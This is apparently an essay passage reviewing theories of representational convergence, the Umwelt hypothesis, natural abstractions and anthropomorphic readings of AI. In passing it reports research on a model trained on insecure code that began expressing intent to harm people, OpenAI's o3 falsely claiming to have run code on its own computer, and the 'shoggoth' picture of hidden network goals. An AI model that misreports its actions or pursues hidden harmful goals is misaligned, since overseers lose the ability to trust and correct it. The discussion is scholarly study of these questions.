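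*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other car. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the set grew to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger set alone does not explain the drop. Agreement also held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

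A score of 0.008 is still far above chance in a set that large, so the two kinds of model share something. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and call this "overlapping Umwelten".

The Platonic representation hypothesis also faces philosophical objections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some measured alignment may reflect accidental correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align, but argues that the endpoint Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), the Platonic hypothesis also remains largely untested for models that predict the effects of actions. This is a serious gap when studying Umwelten, because an Umwelt includes what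 a system can do.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues explain alignment differently. They hypothesize that two systems share representations to the extent that they developed under the same constraints. An animal's constraints include its surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, while a network's include its architecture, training data and objective. The hypothesis predicts partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations.

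It also treats representations as local optima, meaning that each is a good compromise under particular constraints and may be a poor one under others. Seeing the whole visual field as sharply as the centre of gaze would require a brain about ten times larger, and an animal that needs to flee a predator may do better with a blurry image that arrives quickly. Likewise, a network that identifies dog breeds and one that detects tumours pick out different features, without either having a better model of the world.

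On the universality view, differences between systems are errors that more data and capacity would remove. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic and useful, such as the magnetic sense of migratory birds. This is weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues than it appears, because their argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks and receive enough information. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with more brain capacity and data would still not develop human representations, but nobody can run that experiment. They also cite the metamer study as evidence of systematic differences, but it found quirks peculiar to each network, which universality would predict.

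The hypothesis is more persuasive about why current networks resemble human brains. People take the photographs that vision models learn from, mostly in places where people live. People also name the categories, choose the training objectives and design architectures partly inspired by the brain. The tokens that language models receive come mostly from human writing. Bosch and colleagues conclude that these networks all inhabit a human-centred Umwelt. Huh and colleagues had similarly suggested that convergence might partly reflect researchers' efforts to build human-like systems.

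Step 2 of the argument is only partly true of current AI systems. Their sensors and bodies are very different from ours, but they learn from human data for human purposes. The Umwelt idea therefore predicts that the way they represent the world will be only partly alien to us.

Bosch and colleagues propose to test the two hypotheses by training networks under far more varied constraints. These could include neglected senses such as smell and echolocation, images that do not reflect human habits, new objectives, and robot bodies. Researchers would then measure which systems' representations cluster together. Universality predicts one cluster of capable systems with the rest scattered around it, whereas the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis predicts several clusters, each suited to its own constraints. So far Bosch and colleagues have illustrated this only with simulated data.

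The test will work only if researchers specify beforehand which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues allow that constraints may overlap "on a deeper structural level" even when systems look very different. Without a list made in advance, a defender could explain any surprising alignment by finding a shared constraint afterwards.

### Natural abstractions and AI alignment

How alien an AI's concepts are could affect whether people can control it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that most human concepts can be translated faithfully and fairly briefly into the concepts of a powerful AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering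 scale". Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point, and says that a 99% chance of doom would then be reasonable.

He reasons that developers could not get an AI to follow instructions as people mean them if it could not represent what people mean. Such an AI, given the goal of keeping humans around, would preserve whatever fitted its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that also fitted but needed fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlates of human ideas. If natural abstraction holds, methods that depend on shared concepts could work, though none is certain to.

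One commenter objected that an AI unable to grasp human concepts could not learn from human books, and would have to spend decades or longer rediscovering science. Wentworth's thought experiment suggests a reply. He imagines an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict which sounds would lead people to act in ways that served its objective, without using the concept of a person. No real computer could run such a model, so the example shows only that capability without human concepts is conceivable.

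Yudkowsky's reply to the essay was milder than his earlier statement. He expects an AI to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but fewer concepts about actions. He expects the largest differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values among these. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards an intended goal, even when it has the right concept. Wentworth replied that he also doubts that it can. Both therefore think an AI could develop alien goals even if its concepts were not alien.

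The three accounts make different predictions about more powerful systems. In the scenario Wentworth describes, AI concepts become more alien as capability grows. Huh and colleagues predict convergence. Under the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, the outcome depends on whether AI systems keep learning from human data for human purposes.

Current evidence counts against the most extreme version of the alien view, since vision and language models share broad categories and GPT-4 could predict people's emotional ratings of words. But broad agreement may not be enough for safety. The meaning of an instruction to protect people depends on exactly what counts as a person and as harm, and Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models breaks down over fine distinctions. An AI could also represent human values without sharing them. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay expects any AI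 that predicts people well to represent their values explicitly, but sees little reason to think the AI's own values would relate to them in a way people would like.

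## Anthropomorphic and anti-anthropomorphic readings of AI

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something non-human, which is a mistake only when the thing lacks those traits. Calling a chatbot frustrated may be wrong, but not simply because a chatbot isn't human. Anthropocentrism, which treats the human way of perceiving or thinking as the standard for all others, can lead people to overlook an ability because it works differently from ours. Writers on AI disagree about which mistake is more dangerous. Some regard AI systems as human-like, some as alien minds, and some as having no mind and no world of their own.

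### AI as human-like

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the most developed argument for the human-like view. It starts from the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict how documents continue. One of its examples is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. By learning to predict text about many such people, the model becomes able to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", which, on this account, refines one of the characters it can already simulate.

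Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the network from the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, which is more like an author, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers attribute them to David.

This account explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. A programmer who slips flaws into someone else's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more plausible. The same examples no longer had this broad effect when the user's message explicitly asked for insecure code. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's original training text.

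However, people would probably find chatbots human-like even if this account were wrong. In the 1960s, users credited Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA with understanding and empathy, although it only matched simple patterns. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, attributes such reactions to a rule of thumb: we treat anything that answers fluently as though it had a mind because, for most of history, only people produced open-ended, meaningful language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. Grammar may strengthen the impression, since the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts ChatGPT as a speaker. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) warns that users who mistake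 human-like behaviour for real emotion or intent may trust a system too much.

Capraro adds that similar sentences can come from very different processes. People use language as organisms with bodies, needs, memories and obligations, whereas a language model has learned statistical regularities in text.

Marks and colleagues have a good reply, because their evidence does not depend on fluency. Nobody would guess from a chatbot's polished prose that training it on insecure code would make it hostile. But this evidence supports only the claim that the Assistant behaves like a human character. A novelist can describe grief convincingly without anyone grieving, and Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant's emotional language may only mimic the training text.

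Marks and colleagues' account is hard to refute. Models sometimes make mistakes that few people would make, such as contradicting themselves about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues treat the model as an author writing a character, and attribute these mistakes to the author's limitations, in the way that a writer who believes water boils at 50°C will create characters who say so. That is reasonable in each case, but if every strange behaviour counts as a failed attempt to portray a person, none can count against the theory. They do accept that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message, would count against it.

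The later training may also make the Assistant less typical of people. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports how eight models answered a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. As a group, the models scored below the average of 5,171 adults on all four scales. Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive before its later training, and below it on all three afterward. The Assistant may therefore resemble a person with an unusually bleak outlook.

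### AI as an alien mind

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) argues that people should stop measuring other minds against the human one and consider that plants, bacteria and machines might have minds too. He thinks AI forces us to take this wider view, and that refusing to do so makes us more likely to anthropomorphise AI. Evolution produced human minds under particular conditions, so there is little reason to expect every possible mind to resemble them.

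A popular image of the alien view is the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. Here, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the network runs the Assistant but has no goals.

One experiment bears on the choice between these readings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the Assistant likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the experiment, the network from before the later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The model was writing the user's words, so its preference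 was not confined to the Assistant's lines. This could be because the network has preferences of its own or because the Assistant's traits leak into other text. The preference is also not alien, since most people would share it.

Calling a system an alien mind still attributes a mind to it, without giving evidence that it has one. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao criticises the habit of attributing to AI "super" versions of traits people perceive in themselves, such as consciousness and intentionality. The shoggoth is a good example of this, since its secrecy and hidden motives are those of a human schemer.

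Comparing AI systems with animals introduces further assumptions. A tick has a body that it must feed to survive. Lawrence's *What Counts As A Mind?* describes a living being's world as the product of its body, senses and needs. Someone who says that a chatbot has its own Umwelt, as a bat does, may therefore imply without argument that the chatbot also has something at stake.

Extraterrestrials are also a poor comparison for AI systems because an extraterrestrial who described pain would not have learned to do so from human descriptions of it. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should presume sophisticated aliens to be conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw this presumption for systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness.

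Defenders of the alien view can drop these assumptions. In a 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2025), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick denies that current AI has consciousness or emotions, but finds that people can work with it most easily if they think of it as an "alien person". This may be useful advice, but it is no longer a claim that AI has a mind. Anyone who does make that claim needs to say which mental capacities the system has and give evidence for each. Unusual representations alone are not enough, because a vision network without a mind can still group images in ways no person would.

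### AI as having no mind or world

Lawrence argues that people have more in common with a bacterium than with a chatbot. A bacterium senses and acts in a loop like Uexküll's functional cycle, whereas a language model predicts tokens without meaning or agency of its own. She draws on the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness may arise only in living things that produce and maintain themselves. Emmeche has similar doubts about robots, as do Durt, Froese and Fuchs about language models.

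Freire and colleagues recount a thought experiment about meaning by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A highly intelligent octopus listens to messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the people. It chats plausibly until a good reply requires connecting the words to circumstances it can't observe.

A language model has a world in the selective sense of Umwelt, since it receives and produces tokens. The view that it has no world is more plausible if it is about meaning or experience.

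Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that critics can also underestimate what models can do. One mistake, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability it tests. In one study they discuss, researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. Models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question had also required the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.

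In another case, people had outperformed models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. Given a few examples, models did as well as people or better. A model may also need more time. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." At first it favoured "jars", but after more rounds of internal processing it switched to "glow sticks".

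Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing an ability because a model achieves it in a non-human way. They would call a network competent at addition if it had learned a general method, even one that no person uses. Unlike a memorised list of sums, such a method works for new numbers. They accept human thinking as a starting point for judging systems that learn from human text, but not as a requirement, though some critics may reply that it is the only proper standard. If the definition of a skill included having a brain, no experiment could show that a computer had that skill.

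*Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes Bender's perspective on language models as anthropocentric. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, also object to assuming that models should take tests made for people, but they call the assumption anthropomorphic. Both labels can fit, because researchers who use such a test may assume that a model resembles a person and then mark it down where it doesn't.

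Someone who denies that AI has a mind can accept most of these points, since a pocket calculator adds without experiencing anything. A model's success on a test can mislead, as can its failure. Freire and colleagues call one such case the "facsimile problem": a model that answers a moral question well may be reasoning about it or reproducing patterns from its training data. Anyone who blames the test for a failure needs to show that the model succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

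Research using the board game Othello makes it harder to maintain that models handle only surface patterns. Freire and colleagues describe a network that was trained only to predict legal moves but developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's behaviour changed. Whether AI systems have subjective experience is a separate question. In a survey cited by Freire and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that such systems existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

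### The same dispute over animals

Students of animal behaviour have long argued about the same two mistakes. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) coined "anthropodenial" for blindness to the human-like characteristics of animals, or to the animal-like characteristics of people. He describes Georgia, a chimpanzee who would fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, wait with her lips closed, and then spray them. A behaviourist might say that people's surprise had rewarded her for doing this before. De Waal thinks it simpler to credit her with mischief. He argues that because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, similar behaviour most likely comes from similar mental processes.

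In *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence*, Smits complains that a later book by de Waal replaces one dogma with another. De Waal's 1997 article is more cautious. In it, he notes that a grinning rhesus monkey may look delighted, but primatologists have learned that these monkeys bare their teeth when intimidated. He wants researchers to use the resemblance between people and animals to form testable ideas.

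Gordon Burghardt had already named this approach critical anthropomorphism. A researcher asks what she would do in the animal's place, then uses what is known about its senses, body and way of life to turn her answer into a testable hypothesis. The psychologist Clive Wynne objected that everyday words for mental states name behaviour without explaining it. In *Critical Anthropomorphism, Uncritical Anthropocentrism, and Naïve Nominalism* (2007), Burghardt agrees that naming a behaviour does not explain it, but replies that critics should judge how scientists test a hypothesis rather than how they thought of it.

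Researchers can anthropomorphize animals even when they avoid emotional language. In *Crotalomorphism*, Rivas and Burghardt (2002) discuss an experiment on fruit flies, whose males flap their wings during courtship. The researchers thought the sound was essential, so they clipped some males' wings and expected them to mate less, but those males mated more than the others. A reviewer suggested that the lighter stumps might vibrate faster, and that females respond to vibrations too faint for people to feel. Rivas and Burghardt call overlooking such differences in perception "anthropomorphism by omission". A tester makes the same mistake by forgetting that a language model receives "strawberry" as tokens rather than letters.

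### Applying critical anthropomorphism to AI

A researcher who suspects that a model is panicking can test this as a hypothesis by finding out what input the model receives and what its training rewarded, then looking for a prediction that would be false if the model were merely imitating people who panic. Some of a model's statements are easy to check. For example, OpenAI's o3 sometimes generated statements that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, but it had no such computer.

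Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. A state that works like panic would explain this, but the model might also be imitating stories in which panicking people make bad decisions. If researchers found an internal feature that produced both the words and the poor play, they could suppress it and see whether the play improved. An improvement would show that the state affects behaviour, but not that the model feels anything.

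De Waal's argument from kinship doesn't apply to language models because, as Aether Mug's *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* points out, there is no "degree of closeness" between people and a model such as DeepSeek R1. A greater difficulty is that models learn to talk like humans. Rhesus monkeys did not learn to grin from people, so primatologists could correct their first impression of the grin by watching when the monkeys grinned. A model has learned from countless descriptions of when people panic and what they say, so imitation would also produce words that fit the situation.

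A model's denial that it has feelings is no more reliable than a claim to have them, because developers can train it to deny them. Marks and colleagues think such training could backfire by teaching the network to portray an Assistant that hides what it feels. Critical anthropomorphism therefore works best for studying what a system detects and how it uses that information, because researchers can test both without relying on the model's self-reports.

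### A chatbot pictures a sunset

Suppose a user describes the sun setting behind a lighthouse, with a fishing boat to the left, and a chatbot writes, "I can picture the sunset you describe."

On the persona account, the network produces this line because it is portraying an attentive, human-like character who would say it. This doesn't imply a mental image, since people often say such things out of politeness, including some who have no mental imagery. It would support the account if the features active here were also active when people in stories picture a scene, and if the line disappeared when the model played a character unlikely to say it. If changing the character made no difference, that would count against the account.

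Someone who sees an alien mind in the model infers that it has an internal state that serves some of the functions of picturing, in a form unfamiliar to people. Researchers could test this by asking the model where the boat would appear from the far side of the lighthouse (the correct answer is on the right). They could then look for internal activity that encodes the boat's position, alter it, and see whether the answer changed. If the model handled stock sunsets but failed on unusual layouts, that would be evidence against a general ability to represent scenes. Success would show that the model represents the scene, but showing that it has an alien mind would require further evidence, such as goals that persist across the characters it plays and that its training does not explain.

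Suppose a user describes a boat at sunset and a chatbot replies, "I can picture it." Someone who denies that the chatbot has a mind infers only that people often write such sentences after descriptions of sunsets. Their case would be stronger if the chatbot also claimed to picture the sunset when the user had forgotten to include the description. If the chatbot used an internal representation of the scene's layout to answer questions, that would refute the claim that it handles only surface patterns of words. The skeptic could still accept that the model keeps track of the boat and deny that it experiences anything. Neither "I can picture it" nor "I can't picture anything" can settle that disagreement, because training can produce either reply.
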